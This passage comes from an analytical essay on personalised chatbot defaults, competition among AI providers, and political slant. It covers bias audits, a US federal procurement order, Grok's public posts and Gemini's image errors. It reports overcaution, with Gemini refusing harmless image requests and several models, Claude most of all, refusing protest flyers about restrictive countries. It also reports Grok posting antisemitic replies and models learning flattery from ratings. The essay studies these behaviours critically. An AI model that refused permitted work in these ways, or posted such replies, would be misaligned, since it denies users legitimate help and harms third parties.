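with no negative weights. Each provider's interests split into a separate part for each user, and each user's interests are a mixture of the providers' interests in her. No single provider has to want what she wants. One may care only about how cheap her treatment is and another only about how fast it works, while she cares about both. *Strong Market Alignment* requires more, namely that each provider's payoff is itself a mixture of the users' payoffs.

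Under the weak condition, personalised competition serves every user nearly as well as a perfectly aligned provider would if it knew only what the competing providers all know. This is true in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no provider would gain by changing its rules alone. If a user got less than this, any provider could offer her the ideal rule, and she would accept it without affecting anyone else's conversation. In equilibrium, no provider gains from making this offer, so it cannot increase any provider's F for her. Her payoff is a mixture of those Fs, so she could not gain from the offer either, which contradicts the assumption that she was getting less.

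The guarantee fails if each provider must use the same rule for every user. In a numerical case of the counterexample, two providers know a number between 1 and 1,000, and two users do not. A user gets 1 for naming the number, 0.01 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong guess, so an uninformed user declines. The first provider gets 0.25 if user 1 names the number and 0.75 if user 2 declines. The second provider gets the same payoffs with the users swapped. A provider gets 0.25 if both users learn the number and 0.75 if neither does, so both providers reveal nothing, and each user gets 0.01 instead of 1. If providers can use different rules for different users, the first informs user 1, the second informs user 2, and both users get 1.

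A new user can cause the same problem. In another example, a single provider prefers to inform its only user, who gets a payoff of 1. A second user then joins, and the provider strongly prefers to keep that user uninformed. Under a common rule, the provider stops informing either user, and the first user's payoff falls to two-thirds. This is an effect through the default, since she would recover if the second user left and the provider reconsidered. In the personalised game, existing users keep their guarantee when someone new joins.

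Strong Market Alignment can make the anonymous game work, for instance when one rule is best for all users, but it is harder to satisfy than the weak condition. Collina and colleagues compared language models' answers to survey questions with those of American demographic groups, treating the models as providers and the groups as users. Mixtures of more models matched the groups better, although very conservative people were the hardest political group to match. Errors were 30 to 40 per cent larger for the strong condition than for the weak one. These results are only indirect support, because the models were not competing and the test measured average errors, while the theorems need limits on the worst ones.

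The result also depends on users comparing providers carefully and on separate rules costing nothing. It requires competition, because a single provider could use private conversations to mislead each user in a different way. Since each user's payoff does not depend on what the others do, the result does not cover Ruth's objections to other people's chatbots.

### The argument for personal preferences

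Gârbacea thinks developers should stop training models mainly on pooled preferences, because these describe an average user who may not exist. If 60 per cent of raters want direct answers and 40 per cent want caveats, pooled training favours directness. If people split 60–40 on three independent preferences, only about 22 per cent are in the majority on all three.

She calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, because people with unusual tastes gain and nobody else loses. That is right for tone, as long as the extra cost is small. For conduct that affects others she wants limits, and proposes three categories:

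- Providers should personalise style, length and technical level freely.
- They should personalise answers on value-laden topics only with safeguards, such as letting users inspect and correct what the system has inferred.
- They should keep factual accuracy, safety information and content that could harm third parties the same for everyone.

The difficult cases concern emphasis, which she groups with style as mainly affecting the user. Two accurate summaries of a ballot measure can lead to different votes, as the two readings of California's campaign finance measure suggested. A user's choice of summary can therefore have a small effect on her neighbours through her vote.

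Critics worry most about *filter bubbles*, in which people meet only views they already hold. Kirk and colleagues warn that personalised models could strengthen existing beliefs, particularly because models already tend to echo their users. They base this warning on experience with social media and recommendation systems, and did not measure the effect in chatbots. Gârbacea accepts the risk but replies that pooled models narrow opinion too. She cites a study in which extensive use of language models was followed by a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. She proposes making personalised models include some opposing views, but this would be another default that some users would want to turn off.

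Flattery is a different problem because the user may enjoy it. GPT-4o's users probably got flattery because of other people's ratings. That wouldn't happen if each person's ratings shaped only their own model, but flattery could still harm those who enjoy it.

The safety objection is partly practical. Gârbacea would keep safety rules universal, but the safety losses that Dong and colleagues measured came from training on ordinary preferences, not from requests for a less safe model. A provider with a million adapters would need a way to check all of them. So would outside auditors, because testing one version would no longer show how the model treats everyone.

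### How many versions are worth having

Economists have studied a similar choice for governments. In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), Wallace Oates showed that letting each region choose its own best level of a public good is at least as good as imposing one level on all, if local provision costs no more than central provision and one region's choice does not affect another.

How much regional defaults improve on a single default depends on where people live. If Maya lives in one country and Tom and Lena in another, regional defaults achieve the full gain of 6 dollars. If Maya and Tom live in the same country, its best default is frank, which is worth 6 − 3 = 3 dollars. Lena's country chooses the reserved default, so the total is 3 dollars, which is still better than the 1 dollar from a frank default everywhere.

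Separate versions usually cost more than one shared version. Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore modeled the same problem for countries in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). In their model, people are spread evenly along a line and each country has one government. A larger country divides the cost of government among more taxpayers, but more of them are far from the government in location or preferences.

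For a chatbot, the line could run from the gentlest tone to the bluntest. Let *n* people be spread evenly along it, let *a* be what a user loses when the nearest version is a whole line's length away, and let *k* be the cost of each version. With *N* evenly spaced versions, the average distance is 1/(4N), so the total cost is

kN + an/(4N)

and it is lowest when

N = √(an/(4k))

With a million users, a loss of 4 dollars a month and versions that cost 10,000 dollars a month each, the best number of versions is 10, for a total cost of 200,000 dollars a month. Either one version or 100 would bring the total to 1,010,000 dollars, almost all of it from poor fit with one version and from upkeep with 100. If each version cost only 100 dollars a month, the best number would be 100, so a hundredfold fall in cost justifies only ten times as many versions. Written instructions cost so little that everyone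 can have their own, but a separately trained model is worth its cost only if a large group uses it.

Alesina and Spolaore also found that when people vote on borders, they generally end up with more countries than would be best. Chatbot users could likewise split among too many models if each group that left for its own model raised the cost for those who stayed.

### Complaints that remain

Separate models can resolve some complaints that separate settings cannot. Changing a preset does not shorten a user's wait in a shared queue, but running the model on a private machine does. A user who asks for honesty may still notice habits that the model learned from other people's ratings, and would need a model with different weights to avoid them. Running an open model may remove even a refusal that no setting can turn off, but it may also remove that refusal for someone planning a poisoning,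 so this remedy can shift a burden from legitimate users to victims.

Suppose Ruth now has her own model on her own computer, with every setting as she likes it. If she still has a complaint, the harm must come from what other people do with their models, or from her knowing about it, rather than from her answers, her waiting time or a default that someone chose for her.

Her fear that misinformed voters will raise her taxes is about a harm outside the model. Her dislike of Dan's jokes is a meddlesome preference, and more separation can make it worse because every new setting gives her something else to object to.

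Someone may want everyone to use the same default because she fears that people whose chatbots emphasise different facts will find it harder to agree on a budget. Researchers can look for evidence of that effect. But if she would object to the variety even when it did no damage, she wants a say in what other people read.

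## Disputes over political slant

A conservative who asks a chatbot about the death penalty and gets only the arguments against it may object both because she wanted a different answer and because she fears the same answer will sway millions of other voters. A private copy of the model with her own settings could give her the answer she wanted, but it would not change the answer other voters get.

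### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post put more than two dozen political questions to the models behind six chatbots. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, explains that the newspaper left personalisation off and told each model to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Business Today and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* give the results for the best-known chatbots:

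| Model | Only left-leaning | Both sides | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (ChatGPT) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 per cent of its answers. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, did so in 50 per cent.

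The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, so the gap between Claude's 43 per cent and Grok's 40 amounts to one answer. The larger gaps are harder to attribute to chance, because the Post asked each question five times and got similar percentages. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers.

Subtracting the right-only share from the left-only share gives Grok and Gemini the same overall lean, 7 points to the left. Yet Gemini's users nearly always get both sides, while Grok's get only one side about three times in four. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that a single left-right scale is not enough to describe a model's politics.

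The word limit may exaggerate the slant. In a 300-word answer, a model might give 180 words to the left-leaning case and 120 to the right-leaning one. Limited to 30 words, it may drop the shorter case, and the Post would record a one-sided answer. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. But Gemini gave both sides within the same limit, so the limit did not force any model to choose. The Post also sent its questions straight to the models with its own instructions, so it did not test ChatGPT or Claude exactly as people use them.

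The questions came from an earlier study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that more than 10,000 Americans in that study rated answers from 24 models. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. Because the study allowed longer answers, the leftward lean is not just a product of very short ones.

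The other companies' rankings are less stable. Raters in the earlier study found DeepSeek's models roughly neutral and ranked models from xAI, the company behind Grok, as the second most left-leaning. In the Post's test, DeepSeek ranked near the top for left-only answers, and Grok gave the most right-leaning ones. The models had changed between the two tests, and the public may judge slant differently from a reporter.

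### How companies and outsiders measure neutrality

Anthropic tests its models with pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republicans'. An AI grader checks whether the model helps equally well with both. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives scores on 1,350 pairs: 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The Claude models had Anthropic's usual system prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports 98.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5.

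These scores are consistent with the Post's results, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean left when somebody asks it a plain question.

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as covering only one side or stating a political opinion as the model's own. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 per cent. Angry liberal questions biased the models' answers more than angry conservative ones did.

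OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT's actual responses show any political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, for example, almost a tenth of those could be biased.

Both companies rely on AI graders. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. But graders that agree can still make the same mistake. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often classify neutral news articles as left-leaning.

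Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT in the accounts of 167 users in five states with close Senate races, a week after the November midterms. Each account answered the same questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Switching memory on or off changed the political slant of the answers slightly more than repeating the questions did. The shift towards the user's own party was only 0.08 standard deviations and could have been chance.

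In the same audit, some questions named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom the user should have voted for. ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat, compared with 2 of 576 before the election. These preliminary results suggest that even when ChatGPT can use memory to personalise its answers, conservatives and liberals get nearly the same political default.

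### Who causes a slanted answer

Suppose Helen is the conservative who asked about the death penalty. If every liberal stopped using ChatGPT and the default stayed fixed, she would get the same answer. Whether other users affect her answer depends on question 2 of the test, which lets the default adjust.

Helen bears a participation externality if the slant comes from pooled ratings, but not if it comes from the web pages the model learned from, because then the default would lean the same way with different customers. None of these tests can distinguish between the two causes.

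The results for Grok and Arya count against the explanation that companies slant their models on purpose. Elon Musk, who controls Grok's maker, xAI, has complained for years about "woke" chatbots, and Gab wanted Arya to be conservative, yet both models gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their answers.

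Helen also wants the objectivity that OpenAI states as its default. If the Post's figures are right, she is complaining that the product falls short of its maker's own standard. OpenAI's real disagreement is with someone who thinks the case against the death penalty is correct and finds a balanced answer misleading.

That disagreement may involve fewer people than the public argument suggests. In the Stanford and Dartmouth study, people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their party. Survey preferences are only a rough guide to what people want in daily use, but if they hold there, a move towards balance would help most users on both sides, and nobody would need to bargain over it.

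Helen's fear about other voters depends on a default's slant changing how they vote, but the persuasion experiments did not measure how much a default's ordinary slant does this. A March 2026 survey by Westwood's laboratory found that few Americans use AI to understand politics directly, although nearly half occasionally use it for news.

Critics often mix factual errors with matters of emphasis. Fox News reports complaints from the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog. One is that ChatGPT denied in January that the activist Charlie Kirk had been assassinated. That answer is wrong whatever the reader's politics. Another is that three chatbots, asked for news of a Democratic Senate candidate, said little about his offensive old Reddit posts. Editors could reasonably differ on how prominently to mention those posts, so this complaint is mostly a disagreement about emphasis.

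The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports an audit by the company Forum AI in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 per cent of the time. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers contained a factual error, and almost 52 per cent of Grok's did. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. The factual errors give the strongest grounds for claiming harm to an election, because a voter misled about a fact has lost something by her own standards.

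### The government as a customer

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when people ask for facts, and to be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

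Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing policy, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to tell agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must include the two principles in new contracts and, where practicable, should add them to existing contracts before extending those contracts. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their procedures. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists the guidance as in force from that date and due to lapse on 11 December 2027.

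A buyer may choose the political slant of its own assistant, just as a magazine may run a partisan assistant on a shared model. Some Democrats feared that the order would tilt everyone's chatbot to the right. It would affect ordinary ChatGPT users in this way only if OpenAI changed the shared model to win or keep federal contracts.

Whether a provider would change a shared model to satisfy a government agency depends on its costs. If a written instruction satisfies the agency, nobody else is affected. If the agency needs a differently trained model, the provider might have to choose between building a separate version for 5 million dollars a year and changing the shared model, which would lose it 2 million in business from other customers. It would then change the shared model, even if its other users together valued the old default at 10 million. This would be a preference externality with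 the government as the large customer.

Providers will probably comply with the guidance without retraining a model for everyone. At a minimum, agencies must ask for a usage policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Major providers already publish much of this. An agency that wants more can ask about customisable instructions, which apply only to its own use, and Vought advises against demanding sensitive data such as a model's weights. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and giving existing contracts little scrutiny. This weak oversight also gives providers little reason to retrain.

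There is some evidence of wider pressure. In November 2025 Anthropic publicised its neutrality work and added instructions on even-handedness to its chatbot's system prompt, which applies to all users. Fortune (2025) reported this in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". But Anthropic says it has trained Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, well before the order, so the timing is weak evidence of pressure. Brookings, a research institute, tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. The Post tested ChatGPT's model eleven months after the order and found that it still leaned heavily left.

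The White House's chatbot is a clearer case of a buyer adjusting its own product. Leeman (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Chatbot No Longer Refuting All His Wild Claims* that the White House appears to have altered the chatbot in September 2026 so that it stopped contradicting some of Trump's statements. The change did not affect ChatGPT or Claude, but it did affect members of the public who consult the government's chatbot. If the statements are false, the change is hard to reconcile with the order's first principle.

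In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, proposed treating the pursuit of "undisclosed ideological objectives" through a chatbot as possible consumer fraud, according to The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)*. The proposal would reach much further than the purchasing rules because it would cover models sold to anyone. The magazine objects that the administration in power would decide what counts as ideological.

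The New Republic's *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* argues that such pressure is already having effects. It reports that the commission's chairman warned Apple in February about favouring left-wing news sources, and that Apple later included the conservative outlet Newsmax among the sources for its Siri assistant. Apple has not said why it chose Newsmax, and its list also includes the BBC, CNN and The Guardian. If the warning was the reason, a regulator's preference changed the default for every Siri user, including those who had no complaint.

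### Grok's public replies

Grok answers people in private chats and replies publicly on the social network X when a user mentions it. In May 2025 it began answering unrelated posts with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

In July 2025 xAI allowed Grok to be "politically incorrect" as long as it kept to the facts. Grok then praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder attributes such statements both to xAI's neglect of safety rules and to users who steered Grok towards them.

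Suppose Miriam is reading a discussion of the weather on X when a stranger mentions Grok and it posts an antisemitic reply. She would have been better off if the stranger had not used Grok, and having her own copy of the model would not remove the reply. If the reply encourages someone to threaten her, she is harmed whether or not she reads it. This harm occurs outside the model, and the case for calling it an externality is much stronger than it is for a slanted private answer. Unlike Ruth, who objected to jokes she never saw, Miriam has the post in front of her without having asked for it.

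The user who prompts a model is not always to blame for its output. In May, Grok answered unrelated questions with a claim about South Africa, so charging users for their questions would have been pointless. xAI could prevent the harm most easily, by correcting a few lines of Grok's instructions. Users who deliberately provoked Grok's responses in July share the blame with xAI.

Other changes to Grok that summer led to ordinary disputes over a default. The New Republic recounts that when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok named falling birth rates instead. The New York Times put 41 political questions to several versions and found that by 11 July Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of them and left on about a third. A private user who dislikes these changes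 disagrees with Musk. No other user imposed them on her, and she can choose another chatbot.

Readers of X cannot avoid the public replies so easily. Blocking Grok's account would hide its posts from Miriam but not from the person who might threaten her. xAI has published Grok's instructions, which Anthropic used in its comparison. Publishing them helps outsiders find out why the answers changed, but only after people have read the posts. A stricter default for public replies would address the problem better, because a private user can agree to provocative answers for herself but not for the other people who read public replies.

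Two weeks after the July posts, Trump signed the order on neutrality. In September 2025 the federal purchasing agency made Grok available to every federal agency for 42 cents each. The New Republic takes the deal as a sign that the campaign against bias was never about neutrality. The purchasing guidance did not exist at the time, but the deal shows that the July posts had not disqualified xAI.

### Editorial choice and the missing middle

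Both political camps argue that a slanted default endangers democracy. After the midterms, Vice President JD Vance said that nearly all the builders of powerful models were progressives who would embed their worldview in every answer. The New Republic replied that there was no evidence of this, and that Musk was the only owner caught changing answers to suit his politics. Evidence of an owner's intentions would matter for trust, but the harm to other people depends on what users read and do, so an accidental slant can change as many votes as a deliberate one.

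Others regard a chatbot's politics as an editorial choice, like a newspaper's. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall thinks letting companies set their models' politics could lead to healthy competition between informed views, or to media controlled by a few billionaires. He told Harrison that separate models for different views would lower the stakes, because no company would dictate values to everyone, though people might hear only what they already believe.

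On the editorial view, Helen's complaint about the answers she herself gets is a reason to switch models, but switching works only if she can tell what she is switching to. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, wants companies to state their values so that users know what they are using. But a statement of values is not enough, and users would learn more from published test results. A conservative who chose Arya for its label, for example, would have got only left-leaning arguments half the time, at least in short answers.

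Many scholars believe that no default can be neutral, since even a middle position is a position. Schaul reports their argument that a middle position tends to favour the stronger side. Hall accepts that cautious answers can reinforce the status quo. Suppose a chatbot gives equal space to keeping and abolishing the electoral college. A reader who had no opinion may still have none after reading the answer, and the electoral college survives unless people act to change it.

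Somebody also has to decide which questions have two sides. Only Gemini gave an argument for using the American military to conquer territory for its resources. A user may reasonably consider balance on this question a bias. The Decoder similarly objects that some of the right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

The political middle also differs between countries. The Post counted support for single-payer healthcare as left-leaning, while in Denmark tax-funded care for all is long-established policy. In an audit described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Danish researchers placed the models along two political dimensions using statements from the questionnaires that Danish candidates answer.

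If these critics are right that no default is neutral, Helen cannot start from an entitlement to one. Her complaint about her own answers is then a preference for one default over another, to be weighed against other people's preferences. The argument does not apply in the same way to her fear about other voters, because researchers can compare the effects of two defaults without calling either neutral.

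Some defaults can be fairer than others even if there is no perfect midpoint. Anthropic's paired requests check whether a model helps a Republican as well as it helps a Democrat with the same task, which doesn't require a midpoint. But someone must decide which requests form a fair pair. If the evidence for one side is much weaker, a model that writes two equally convincing essays treats the users alike but misrepresents the strength of the evidence.

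## Disputes over culture, images and national censorship

Disputes over political slant are hard to settle because people disagree about where the middle is. Google's Gemini chatbot made mistakes in February 2024 that were much easier to identify. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini's image generator produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to produce pictures of white people.

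### Gemini's pictures of people

Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini's image feature, launched three weeks earlier, to show a range of people when someone asked for football players or a person walking a dog. Google assumed that its users, who come from all over the world, would not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

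Google intended users to be able to override Gemini's default of showing a range of people. Raghavan wrote that anyone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one, so adding a few words to the prompt should have been enough. When Gemini refused such requests, users could not override the default by being more specific.

Suppose Ingrid, a teacher, asks Gemini for a picture of Vikings for a worksheet and gets a historically inaccurate one. While the default stays fixed, other people's use of Gemini does not affect her picture. But Google chose the default with a worldwide audience in mind, so other users' tastes influenced it, and Ingrid may bear a small participation externality. Serving that audience did not require inaccurate Vikings, however. A rule that showed a range of people when asked for dog walkers, and historically accurate Vikings when asked for Vikings, would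 suit Ingrid and nearly everyone else.

That rule leaves a smaller dispute about requests that do not specify who should appear. A picture of one dog walker has to show someone of some ethnicity, and people may reasonably disagree about how often it should be their own. A user who dislikes the default can specify what she wants in the request or save an instruction.

Such a setting does not address how the pictures affect other people. One worry is that children will learn bad history from false historical pictures. Another is that a generator that always draws doctors from one ethnic group will reinforce a stereotype. Both claims are about harm outside the model and need evidence that people see the pictures and come to believe something false or damaging.

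The February controversy provides little evidence of either harm. The pictures spread widely because people were pointing out the errors, so most viewers probably knew they were wrong. An unlabelled picture in a schoolbook would be more likely to mislead. Someone who simply dislikes the thought of strangers receiving pictures of diverse dog walkers has a meddlesome preference, like Ruth's objection to Dan's jokes.

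Google ended the complaints about inaccurate pictures by pausing the generation of all pictures of people, including kinds that nobody had complained about. It began restoring the feature in August 2024, starting with paying subscribers and using a newer model, Imagen 3. For about six months, a user who wanted a cartoon dog walker had to use another tool. The critics' complaints prompted the pause, but Google could have avoided the whole disruption most easily by testing historical requests before the launch.

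### Refusals to criticise leaders

The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but not one criticising the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. The finding comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust. The study included one of Meta's models, but the Board says Meta had no role in the study.

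The Board tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It chose five countries that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and compared them with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. For each country it named four targets, such as the leader and the government. It sent each model seven requests about each target, five times each, and got 13,524 usable responses. All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia.

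Two of the requests were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average the models refused 14 per cent of these for the freer countries and 34 per cent for the restrictive ones. The gap varied greatly between models:

| Model | Refusals, freer countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
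| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Some of the Board's figures conflict. The Board reports that Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, but elsewhere gives it a 25 per cent refusal rate for Taiwan. Small differences between models therefore deserve little weight, though a gap as large as Claude's is harder to dismiss.

The other requests showed no such gap. For both groups of countries, models refused 41 per cent of requests for a yes-or-no opinion about a government and more than 90 per cent of requests to justify or joke about violence.

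Suppose Amy is organising a legal protest in Brisbane against the Chinese government, and a chatbot refuses to write her flyer. The Chinese government may have harmed her, though no other user has. That depends on whether the chatbot would have written the flyer if China had different laws. If China repealed its laws tomorrow, this model would still refuse, because its weights would be the same. A later model might write the flyer, depending on why this one refused.

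The provider might have a policy of respecting foreign speech laws everywhere. Calvet-Bademunt (2026), in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*, warns that many technology companies apply the same policies worldwide, so foreign governments may influence the answers that American voters get. Gemini 3 Pro's refusals sometimes cited Thailand's *lèse-majesté* law, which makes it a crime to insult the monarchy. But the Board cautions that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain its behaviour. When Claude refused a request about Turkey's president, it wrote, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country," yet the same model wrote all five of the flyers requested against Trump.

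Refusals might also come from a general concern for protesters' safety. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive countries, they mentioned risk in 57 per cent of their explanations, compared with 12 per cent for the freer countries. Such advice may be sensible for someone in Bangkok, but it is much less useful to Amy. Speech laws do not seem to explain all the refusals. Taiwan does not punish criticism of its leaders, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four freer countries.

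The Board could not determine the cause, but it suspects that the more consistent refusals come from the later stages of training, when companies shape a model's behaviour. The differences between models support this and also show that a provider can avoid the gap. Grok 4 Fast was less strict about violence than most of the others, but GPT-5.2 refused more than 97 per cent of the violent requests and still treated the two groups of countries alike. Whatever the cause, the provider could probably prevent the refusals more easily than anyone else.

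### State media in the training data

A state can also influence a model through its training text, without anyone applying the state's laws. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large public collection of training text for passages that overlapped with news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which was 1.64 per cent of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the wording.

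Next, they gave a small Llama model extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. After it was trained on 6,400 articles scripted by the state, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a smaller effect. This comparison matters because Chinese writers might praise their country without any instruction from the state, and a foreign reader could hardly call that a harm of censorship.

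Commercial models showed the pattern expected from this experiment. Raters compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mostly within their borders, answers in the local language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues repeated these tests on newer models and got similar results. The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and outsiders cannot see what companies train on, but together the studies are good evidence that state media affects models built abroad.

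They do not explain Amy's refusal very well. The Board asked its questions in English, where Chinese state media has less effect, and favourable answers are different from refusals. The effect matters more for Amy's mother, who also lives in Brisbane but asks her questions in Chinese. In an Associated Press example, ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that "it depends on how you define 'democracy.'"

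Her case resembles the harm from factory smoke more closely than most disputes over defaults do. The Chinese state writes for its own purposes, the text spreads, and a reader abroad gets a worse answer without any say or compensation. The state need not intend this, and the researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots. Changing the settings would not remove what the model has learned. She could ask in English, but only if she reads it well.

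Bargaining with the Chinese government is hardly realistic, so it is again up to the provider to fix the problem. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School, told the Associated Press that developers could avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices. They could also test their models in several languages.

### What Chinese models say about China

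Chinese developers are directly subject to their country's censorship laws. *China Wary of AI Chatbots over Sensitive Issues* (The Japan News, 2023) reports that in February 2023 the Chinese chatbot ChatYuan went offline three days after its launch, apparently because of answers such as one calling the war in Ukraine Russian aggression.

DeepSeek's models were no more likely than some American models to refuse a request for a flyer, and differed mainly in the opinions they gave. In the Oversight Board's tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 60 opinions about China's leaders and institutions, all of them favourable. Of the older DeepSeek-R1's opinions about them, 84 per cent were favourable. Whenever either model answered whether there were good reasons to protest against the Chinese authorities, its answer was no. By contrast, only 2 per cent of R1's opinions about Turkey's government, which is also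 restrictive, were favourable.

The Board ran both models on an American company's cloud service, so moving a model to computers outside China does not remove the political slant from its answers. Amy can avoid that slant by choosing another chatbot. If she picked DeepSeek because it was cheap, its slant on China is a drawback of a product she chose. People in China have fewer alternatives. By late February 2023, the government had told Chinese companies to stop using ChatGPT, whose answers had mentioned forced labour in Xinjiang.

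### Blocked answers and national versions

Some governments restrict only what people in their own country can see. On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts on X. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities also objected to alleged insults to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that the order covered about 50 posts and that people in Turkey could still use Grok itself.

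The block hid posts from some Turkish readers who would have been offended by them and from others who wanted to see them. It did not by itself change Grok for anyone abroad. According to a statement from Grok's account, xAI was removing inappropriate posts and could update the model, which would affect everyone. But Grok had also publicly praised Hitler the same week, so any update may have had little to do with Turkey.

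A national version of a model changes answers before anyone sees them. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working on a ChatGPT for the Emirati government's use with G42, a company chaired by the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. It would use the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the country hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available there, adapted to local law, and would tell users when the law restricted an answer.

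On the same day, 6 February, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) set out rules for such versions. Localisation may change language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, it must indicate in that response what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI makes these promises for products it offers directly to consumers, so it is unclear whether they would cover a version built for a government. OpenAI bans every version from helping with persecution, mass surveillance or the erosion of civic participation.

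Some national versions serve purposes other than politics. OpenAI's pilot in Estonia adapts ChatGPT for students to the local curriculum. In the Emirates, businesses and universities can have their requests processed entirely within the country, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. This changes where the model runs but not how it answers.

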